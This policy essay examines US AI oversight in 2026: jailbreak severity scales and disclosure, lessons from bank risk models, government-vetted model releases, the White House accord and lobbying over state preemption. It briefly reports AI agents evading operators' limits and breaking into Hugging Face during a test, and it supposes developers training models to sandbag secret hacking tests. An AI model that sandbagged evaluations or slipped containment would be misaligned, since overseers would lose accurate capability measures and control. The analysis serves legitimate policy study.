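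A rating could also have two parts, with one number for how dangerous the model's help is and another for how much that help adds to what attackers could get elsewhere. Officials could use the first to decide how good safeguards across the industry should be and the second to decide on an emergency shutdown. Developers may dislike this because a high first number would look alarming in a headline even when the second was zero.

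### Who gives the score?

Developers hear about most jailbreaks first, so they will often be the first to rate them. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit Fable 5 jailbreaks for the company to review. It makes sense for the company to review them because it can reproduce the jailbreaks and knows what the model can do without safeguards, but it also has the most to lose from a bad rating.

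Honest raters could disagree as well. If a jailbreak saves an experienced hacker two days of work, one rater might call this a significant speed-up for an expert, while another might say the expert could have done the work anyway. When Wang and colleagues scored companies' voluntary commitments, two researchers answering yes-or-no questions agreed on only about three-quarters of them, and choosing a number on a scale is harder than answering yes or no.

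Disagreements over a jailbreak's score would be easier to resolve if raters stated what kind of attacker they assumed. In February, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommended that companies studying cyber threats in general state their assumptions, including how skilled the attackers are, from beginners to the best-organised groups. Jailbreak raters could also state which other tools they included in the comparison.

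Outsiders can check part of a score by giving the same task to the public models in Anthropic's comparison. It's much harder to check whether a jailbreak unlocks abilities found only in a model like Mythos 5, because Anthropic chooses who can use that model. An independent rater needs access to the unrestricted model as well as the jailbreak.

### Keeping jailbreaks secret

Publishing a working jailbreak gives attackers access to it, so researchers have good reason to tell the company first and wait until it has a fix. Anthropic's discoverability axis rewards this by scoring a technique 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

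A jailbreak that is kept secret may still be easy to discover. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to CNAS (2026), a security think tank. If the institute's staff keep such a technique to themselves, a rater following Anthropic's draft could give it a 0 for discoverability, even though an attacker with similar skills might find it by the next day. The draft also gives the highest score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, so another rater could follow the same text and give the jailbreak that score.

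This gives developers another reason to want researchers to stay quiet. Silence protects users, but it also lowers the jailbreak's official severity and makes the score harder for others to dispute. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers need effective channels for reporting jailbreaks. Reporting only to the developer wouldn't fix this problem, but researchers could also send a copy to a government laboratory, which could score the jailbreak separately without publishing it.

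The companies have been more open about their scales than the government has been about its own tests. Anyone can read and criticize Anthropic's draft, while the Center for AI Safety reports that officials don't plan to release details of the government's tests. But the public learns little from company scales or government tests unless someone also publishes the results.

### Does a high score oblige anyone to do anything?

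Anthropic's draft does not require a company to fix a Critical jailbreak by a deadline, tell the government or withdraw the model. According to Kumari, the Forum's framework helps companies decide what to fix first. A company could rate a jailbreak of its own model Critical and leave it unfixed for a month without breaking a rule in either scale.

A duty might require a developer to tell CAISI about a High jailbreak within three days and a Critical one within a few hours, and to restrict the affected feature until it had a fix. This would also define which jailbreaks count as "significant" in the settlement of 30 June.

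Attaching duties to the scale would make it more useful, but Esposito and Zhang's model implies that it would also make developers more tempted to manipulate their ratings. A developer that now loses little by rating a jailbreak High might choose Medium if a High rating cost it a week's sales.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS began as a shared way to describe flaws, but payment card companies later built it into their security rules without any need for legislation. A business that accepts cards can fail a required scan because of a flaw rated 4 or higher. A jailbreak scale could likewise become compulsory through the contracts of large customers or insurers.

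Software companies' CVSS ratings can often be compared with the US government's, because its National Vulnerability Database has long published its own scores for many flaws. The jailbreak scales lack this protection. The database has had serious backlogs since 2024, so a government laboratory might also struggle to rescore every jailbreak quickly.

Neither jailbreak scale measures how much damage a jailbreak would do on a particular user's system. A jailbroken chatbot may only produce unpleasant text, but a jailbroken agent with a hospital's passwords could delete the hospital's records. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether anyone gained unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. A company that uses AI agents would have to consider both the jailbreak's rating and what it has allowed its agents to do.

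### Was there an alternative?

Critics object that companies shouldn't design the scale by which governments judge their products. Their best argument is that a developer who helps choose what to measure doesn't need to falsify scores, because the rules can treat its most common failures as harmless. An ordinary user who reads that a jailbreak was rated None will probably think the safeguards worked, when the rating may mean only that other companies' safeguards are no better.

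The main defence of developers writing the scale is that one was needed and the government didn't have one. Politico observed that the technology had advanced faster than the government's ability to define and assess disputes like the one over Fable 5. The developers had the jailbreaks, the models and the staff, and Anthropic published its draft and asked for criticism. If Anthropic had waited for an official scale, the next dispute might have been settled by phone calls again.

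This is a good reason for companies to write the first draft, but a weaker one for letting them decide the final version, especially now that officials, academics and rival developers have two texts to criticise.

Organizations other than AI developers could also design a measure. In March 2026, three months before the Fable 5 dispute, the bug-bounty firm 0DIN expanded its own jailbreak score. The score runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how much prohibited content a model produces on subjects such as illegal drugs and biological threats (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). It doesn't depend on whether attackers could find the same material elsewhere. This prevents companies from excusing one another, but a recipe that anyone can find in a library could also get a high score. The dangers Thal highlights don't include hacking, so 0DIN's score probably wouldn't have helped in June.

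In July the research group FAR.AI published a ranking of whole models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* criticizes developers for describing their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into their component tricks, used software to recombine these into new attacks, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against models from different companies. They found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models. Officials can't use a ranking like this to judge how serious a particular jailbreak is, but they can use it to see which companies have weaker safeguards than their competitors. A jailbreak of one company's model might rate None on the developers' scale because rival models offer the same help, even if that company comes last in the ranking.

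### When banks measured their own risk

Banks provide the best evidence of what happens when regulators let firms supply an important measurement. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called *capital*, so that it can survive if borrowers don't repay. Capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer to hold less of it.

The international banking rules known as Basel II, agreed in 2004, let a bank use its own statistical models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank had to hold. At the basic requirement of 8%, a €100 million loan counted in full requires €8 million of capital. If the bank's model puts the risk of default low enough for the loan to count at half its value, the bank needs only €4 million.

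The argument for letting banks use their own risk models was similar to the one for letting developers rate jailbreaks. Banks knew their borrowers better than regulators did, and a crude standard rule treated safe and risky companies alike. But banks had less freedom than AI companies have with their scales, because supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig tested how well the new system worked in Germany, where banks moved their loans to it in stages. The same bank therefore had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others under the standard rule at the same time. This let the researchers compare the two groups within a bank and check the estimates against how many borrowers defaulted.

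The default rates that banks estimated for regulation were too low by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points. That gap is significant because most companies repay their loans. If a bank predicts that 1% of its borrowers will default and 2% do, it has missed half the defaults. Loans made under the banks' own models also defaulted more often than other loans, even though banks had to hold less capital against them.

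The banks charged higher interest on the loans made under their own models, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than they were telling the regulator. The financial crisis could have led them into an honest mistake, since it began soon after the new system did and a model built on good years would have underestimated defaults in bad ones, but the crisis affected both groups of loans. Large banks gained the most because they could afford to build the models. They took lending business from smaller banks that stayed with the standard rule.

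Regulators let banks keep using their own models but limited what they could gain from them. Under a 2017 agreement, a bank's total risk-weighted lending can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. Banks don't control that standard calculation, whereas a developer's own judgement of capability gain can determine Anthropic's minimum level under CJS.

The comparison has limits. The banks' low estimates directly reduced what they paid every day, while a low jailbreak score doesn't yet directly reduce a developer's costs. But the banks' mistakes were also easier to detect, because researchers can count how many borrowers defaulted. Attackers rarely reveal which jailbreak, if any, they used, so if developers consistently rated jailbreaks of their own models too low, researchers might never have a figure to check the ratings against.

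### Who paid for FrontierMath?

A company can also pay someone else to write a test. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original, very difficult maths problems. The best models at the time solved less than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, but admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open, especially with the mathematicians.

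OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems, and nobody has shown that it broke the promise. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own result. The two scores don't show whether OpenAI had an unfair advantage, because the tests differed. OpenAI had released a different version of the model from the one it announced in December and had used more computing power in its own test, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

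Readers in December couldn't consider the question because they didn't know about the funding when they first saw the result. With the jailbreak scales, the public at least knows from the start which companies are involved. FrontierMath also mattered less, because OpenAI wanted a good score for publicity but didn't need one to sell o3.

Epoch had planned to keep a group of problems from OpenAI as a safeguard. If a model did much worse on these than on the rest, its developer would have had to explain the gap. An outside laboratory could check jailbreak ratings in a similar way, by taking a random sample of the jailbreaks a company had already rated and scoring them again without seeing the company's ratings. If the laboratory repeatedly found a capability gain where the company had reported none, officials would have evidence of bias even though they couldn't trace any attack to a jailbreak.

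## July to October 2026: the government's say over releases, and the agreements the companies signed

In late June 2026, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Developers had by then seen what could happen to a company that argued with officials, and OpenAI agreed, although no statute required it to.

### OpenAI's twenty customers

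The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies.

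OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and was prepared to release it in stages. It hadn't expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI described the arrangement differently in public and in private. It announced that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, but Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. Letting officials approve each customer is a much bigger concession than telling them who the customers are. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

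The government's reason was also new. Officials had withdrawn Fable 5 over a particular jailbreak, but a source told Axios they stepped in on GPT-5.6 because its capabilities were "Mythos-like". OpenAI said Sol, the most powerful version, was better at helping people find and fix software flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. It's reasonable to test a model like that before the public gets it, but the government had published no threshold, so a developer couldn't know in advance whether its model would count as Mythos-like.

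Amazon, whose warning had led to the withdrawal of Fable 5, gained a little from the preview. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* reported that customers could reach GPT-5.6 through Amazon's cloud service. That benefit isn't evidence of why Amazon gave the warning.

OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it kept good tools from the people who needed them, including those defending software. OpenAI went along with it because it thought doing so was the quickest way to a wide release. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, reported that the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release by 8 July.

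Some invented numbers show why agreeing made sense. Say a launch earns a developer 10 a day, and limiting it to a few customers for 14 days costs 9 a day:

14 × 9 = 126.

If the developer launches anyway, officials might order a shutdown like Fable 5's, which lasted 18 days. That would cost 180 in sales and perhaps another 240 from customers who never come back, for a total of 420. The developer should accept the limited launch if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 126 ÷ 420 = 0.3. Before 12 June, a chance that high would have seemed very unlikely because the Commerce Department had never used such an order on an AI model, but two weeks later it was easy to believe. Officials could simply ask OpenAI because they had already shown what they might do if a company refused.

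### Who gets early access?

Anthropic had picked the members of its trusted-access programme, Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could have the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Constantin wrote that both companies' partner lists now needed government approval, and that officials exercised this control through a programme called Gold Eagle (*The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026).

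A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. The denial and the report could technically both be true, since approving a customer is different from approving a release, but a model with no approved customers hasn't been released in any useful sense. The denial is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision the week before to wait for the Commerce Department before releasing GPT-5.6 widely.

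There is a decent argument for giving officials a say. Developers have a commercial reason to include their biggest customers, even if those customers don't run the software that most needs repair. Intelligence agencies may also know things about an applicant that a developer doesn't. For example, officials suspected that Anthropic's South Korean partner had ties to China.

A place on the list is worth a lot of money, and an excluded firm has nobody to appeal to unless the government publishes its criteria. An official who controls the list can do favours for friends or punish critics and leave little evidence. A developer that chose badly would at least have to explain itself to its customers.

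In early July, the Financial Times reported that the US government and AI companies were negotiating more formal arrangements in the form of voluntary standards. These would set benchmarks and timelines for new models and clarify who could use them in the United States and abroad (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*).

### The August testing framework

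Trump's June order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary process for testing models' cyber abilities. Pressure on the agencies grew in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. A White House official said the agencies met the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Much of what outsiders know about it therefore comes from the June order, which specified what officials had to design but not exactly how.

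| Question | What is public | What isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those whose cyber abilities cross a threshold, as decided by the director of the NSA | The threshold, which is classified |
| Which tests? | Assessments of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tasks and the scoring |
| How long? | Up to 30 days of access under the June order | Whether the final framework keeps that limit, and what happens if officials need longer |
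| Who runs them? | The order gives the job to several agencies | How they divide the work, and what part the Commerce Department's testing centre plays |
| Who sees the results? | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | Who decides what is appropriate |
| What follows a bad result? | The order gives officials no power to block a release | Whether they would use export controls instead |
| What did companies ask for? | OpenAI wanted a repeatable process, without customer-by-customer approval as the default | What the companies asked for in the meetings, and what they got |

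The most important gap is what happens after a bad test result. If a test showed that a model could break into a power company, it's hard to imagine officials doing nothing. They could ask for a delay, as they did with GPT-5.6, and the developer would consider the request with Fable 5 in mind.

Some secrecy is sensible, because a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on those tasks to stay under the threshold. But the large developers had read the framework, while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework to be published.

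Open-source developers have particular reason to want the text. They can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so they need to know before release whether officials will consider it dangerous. They also can't limit a model to 20 approved customers, because it would then no longer be open.

Officials may have shown the large companies the framework first because those companies had the models it was written for, so the uneven access isn't evidence that they wanted their rivals kept out. Still, a small developer that learns the rules a year later has to guess at them until then. The government could publish the procedure, the length of the review and how to challenge a result while keeping the tasks secret. Esposito and Zhang recommended much the same division for AI benchmarks.

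### British testers have to wait

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

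Anthropic appeared to have complied already. It hadn't given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff didn't have it. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the government to expand access to foreign partners as quickly as possible.

A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. That makes some sense if a model can find flaws nobody has repaired, because someone could steal access or findings from any extra tester. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones. If the Americans find a flaw and repair only their own systems, the British remain exposed.

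The official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy had changed since 2024, when the American and British institutes tested models together before release.

The harm from the requested delay depends on how long it lasts. If US officials take 30 days and the developer releases the model on day 31, British testers can examine the model only once it is on sale. They may still find a serious jailbreak, but by then attackers will have had the same chance to find it.

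The British institute has been one of the few outside bodies able to test these models early and tell the public what it found, including a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. CAISI, its American counterpart, was reportedly ordered in June to stop publishing its evaluations. Outsiders therefore lose the British institute's assessment and may not see CAISI's either.

Laffont and Tirole's model of regulation implies that a second tester also makes quiet deals harder. An American laboratory that wanted to please a developer, or a White House that wanted a model released before a trade summit, would find it awkward if a British team were about to publish its own results. As far as Politico's account shows, the companies didn't ask for this protection, but they benefit from it.

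### The accord of 29 September

Trump met the heads of the large AI companies at the White House on 29 September. They signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The vice president praised the approach as working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

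The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 voluntary commitments, weren't among them. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists Greg Brockman as OpenAI's signatory, while AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) names Altman.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised something more demanding. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The table compares the accord with these and other earlier promises.

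| Clause | What each company promised | Closest earlier promise or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking systems in unintended ways | The 2023 commitment to test new models for the same three dangers |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | No direct counterpart among the 2023 commitments |
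| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | The yearly audits removed from California's SB 53, and embedded evaluators |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed | No counterpart among the 2023 commitments |
| Regular meetings | Update safety standards together as models improve | The Frontier Model Forum's work since 2023 |
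| Future law | Accept that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law | The 2023 commitments, which were to last until regulation replaced them |

The audit and board clauses are the biggest advance. A year after California dropped its plan to require audits, six companies had promised to hire an auditor.

However, the auditor's job is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. For example, if a filter is designed to stop half of all requests for help with hacking and does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended, even though the other half get through. It would be more useful to assess whether the filter is good enough, which the accord permits but doesn't require.

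Companies also choose their own auditors. Londono (2026) notes this weakness in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute that otherwise welcomes much of the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Embedded evaluators could face the same pressure if the company pays them, but someone who works inside the company during training is likely to notice more than someone who comes in once a year to check the paperwork, which the accord would allow. The accord also contains nothing on Amodei's second proposal, a coordinated pace.

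Trump called the accord "morally binding", and there is no formal way to enforce it. The best available substitute may be the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Londono suggests could hold companies to their public promises. The FTC could easily act against a company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor, but it would have a much harder time with one that hired an undemanding auditor and provided little to examine, since that company would have told the public nothing false.

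The FTC had opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned companies against using safety fears to lobby for rules that would act as a "moat" against competitors. His warning hardly applies to this accord, because the accord places no duties on anyone who didn't sign it.

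### Incident practices and the first deadlines

None of the accord's four layers involves telling the government when something goes wrong. The auditors and the internal team report to the company's own board. In October the standards agency NIST, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices that partly fill the gap.

The practices cover incidents during training and testing in which an AI agent undermines its operators' limits without being told to. According to ExecutiveGov, the recommended steps are to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government. For example, a company testing an agent on a fake hospital network would look for signs that the agent had reached a real one, cut it off, and make sure it had left nothing running there before restarting the test.

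CAISI led the drafting under a new name. On the day of the accord, Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed, so the Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Members of a consortium that NIST runs with outside organisations commented on the practices through a task group on monitoring and containing agents. This is ordinary consultation of the kind Reiss defended, since a developer that has lost control of an agent knows more about how it happened than an official does. A researcher would need the draft from before the group saw it to find out whether the comments weakened the practices. Any weakening matters fairly little while the practices are voluntary, but they would be a natural starting point for a compulsory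 rule.

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that Clayton was considering making incident reports mandatory, and that he cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. He also said that companies are responsible if their AI products hack websites.

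The force was supposed to work with consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). This was the closest the administration came, in its dealings with developers that year, to including the third party that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted. It would matter more if those groups could see the classified framework or the auditors' reports.

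On 3 December, members of the force met the companies and set the accord's first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
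| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet and review compliance |

With these dates, an outsider can at least tell whether a company is late, which was impossible under the original page. But the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check. An auditor could use that month to push for better standards, or a company could set the standards and the auditor's instructions together to suit itself.

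The companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need to develop standards for the audits, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. The Forum had published its scale for rating jailbreaks a month earlier. If it also writes the audit standards, an industry body will have helped define both how serious a safeguard failure is and how auditors should look for one.

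The accord was still voluntary in December. AP quoted Nat Purser, of a research institute that wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, as saying that more powerful models are harder to oversee. An auditor who can't understand why a model acts as it does may have to rely on the company's explanation.

### The government's own interests

The US government buys AI models, uses them for spying and might want to own part of the companies that make them. These interests complicate the usual assumption in discussions of regulatory capture, that the government wants to protect the public and companies try to distract it.

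The NSA has the most awkward combination of roles. It was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, and under the June order its director decides which models need the government's attention. Testing how well a model can hack foreign computers also shows how useful it would be to the NSA. Officials might therefore want to study a model at length for their own purposes, or to keep it from others, including Britain, for longer than safety requires. But the agency's expertise is the best reason to give it the job, since few other parts of government could tell a dangerous hacking model from an ordinary one.

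Government purchasing creates another conflict of interest. In February the Pentagon was bargaining with Anthropic over the terms for using Claude, and by summer other departments had a say over when and to whom the company could sell its models. An official who wants better contract terms could leave a developer worried about its next release without explicitly linking the two. An agency that depends on a model also has a reason to overlook its faults. When Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 in June, federal agencies were on the approved list.

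The evidence for a government stake in AI companies is much weaker. An unsigned news page, puresource-news.netlify.app, reports that Trump had expressed interest in talking to industry leaders about the government taking equity in major AI companies. The page is a poor source for such a consequential idea, and its report concerns the industry in general, not a worked-out plan for OpenAI. The idea isn't far-fetched, though, since the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

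If the government owned 5% of a developer worth $1 trillion, its stake would be worth $50 billion. A safety delay that reduced the company's value by 2% would reduce the stake's value by $1 billion, and an official would have to approve the delay knowing that. Withdrawing a competitor's model might make the stake more valuable. Owning the same share of every developer would remove the reason to favour one of them, but officials would then gain from regulating the whole industry leniently. Supporters could reply that a stake would let the public share in the profits of a technology whose risks it already bears. A fund with no influence over safety decisions could do that with less danger.

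Some officials have also had private interests. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, is a venture capitalist. A model's release date can affect the returns of start-up investors, because some start-ups build products on the model and others compete with it. Carpenter and Moss's standard for companies should apply to him too, so his investments show a possible motive but not that he changed a decision. To show that he did, a critic would need to know which companies he held shares in on the day of a particular decision, whether he took part in it, and what he advised.

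## 2025 to December 2026: lobbying, election money and bills drafted by companies

While the developers negotiated with the White House over particular models, they also tried to influence federal legislation and congressional elections. These efforts are better documented than a phone call to the Commerce Department, because companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter.

### Lobbyists and election groups

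Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, the most of the large developers. The chipmaker Nvidia reported nearly $5 million, up from about $640,000 in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI each reported about $3 million. For Anthropic, that was more than four times its 2024 total.

These figures are a poor guide to influence over AI policy. They cover everything a company lobbies on, which for Meta also includes child safety and competition law. The reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the amount it spent on each, so they don't show what Meta spent on a particular AI bill. The figures also leave out most of the money companies put into elections.

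Some of that money goes to *super PACs*, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest in AI, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and wants light federal rules in place of state ones. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its biggest backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave with his wife and not on behalf of the company. A rival group, Public First Action, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. It is led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

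The early results were mixed. A group allied with Public First Action supported Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly won her primary in March. In Illinois later that month, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Candidates win primaries for many reasons, so these results are weak evidence of what the money did. The spending may matter more as a warning to legislators, who might drop a bill without being asked after seeing a colleague face a million dollars of hostile advertising.

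### Can an industry that disagrees capture anyone?

Stigler's account of regulation works best when the companies in an industry want the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI's president were funding opposite sides of the same elections, and Meta had its own political groups. If Congress did exactly what one of these donors asked, it would displease another.

Rivalry between companies gives the public some protection. A company that learns of a competitor's private request has a good reason to leak it, and legislators are harder to fool when they hear two expert accounts of what an audit costs instead of one. But competitors can still share interests. Every large developer would probably prefer one set of rules to fifty, and most would like to choose their own auditors. Critics who suspect regulatory capture should therefore look hardest at the points where the companies agree, because rivals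 are unlikely to speak up about those.

### Four attempts to override the states

The longest fight has been over *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. Suppose Congress gives companies 15 days to report a safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. If the federal rule is a ceiling, New York's rule no longer applies and companies have 15 days everywhere. Under *floor preemption*, the stricter state rule stays in force, so companies still have 72 hours in New York.

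In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's tax bill, with no federal rules to replace them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" and warning that the country would end up with neither state action nor a national policy, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin was wider than the real opposition, because even the ban's leading supporter, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it had clearly lost.

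Supporters tried again in November, again without success. Trump and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put a ban in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, as Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pointed out that a president can't repeal a state law. He can still make it expensive for a state to keep one, and that threat affects how a legislature bargains, much as the threat of a statute affects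 how a polluting firm bargains.

In February the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the vote, so supporting AI rules didn't destroy his standing with Republican voters. In Colorado, Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's view that the new version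 removes many important safety and testing requirements.

In both cases the outcome suited companies that dislike state rules. Colorado is the only case with public evidence that a developer worked for that outcome, and the state may also have had its own doubts about the law. The industry lost in Connecticut, where Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI bill that the CCIA, a technology trade association that had also complained about the EU's code, had asked him to veto.

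The fourth attempt was meant to offer federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards. But Republicans would need to offer some federal rules to get a bill through.

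### The June draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, looked for months for a Democrat who would agree to preemption before he found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Trahan said she came to support the bill because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos. On 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order on pre-release testing, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

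A discussion draft in Congress would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. They could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditing duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

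A daily penalty is much more severe than California's penalty of $1 million per violation, because a company that ignored one requirement for 90 days could owe $90 million.

The draft also made the auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Few firms would take the job without immunity, because one lawsuit could bankrupt an auditor that approved a model used in a billion-dollar cyberattack. But immunity also means that a careless auditor mainly risks losing its licence.

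Two trade groups representing technology companies supported the draft, while the labour federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen rejected it (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Carson, who also runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake" and that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). His group had bought advertisements in Trahan's home state. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze, predicting that technology companies would use it in court against state laws it wasn't supposed to cover.

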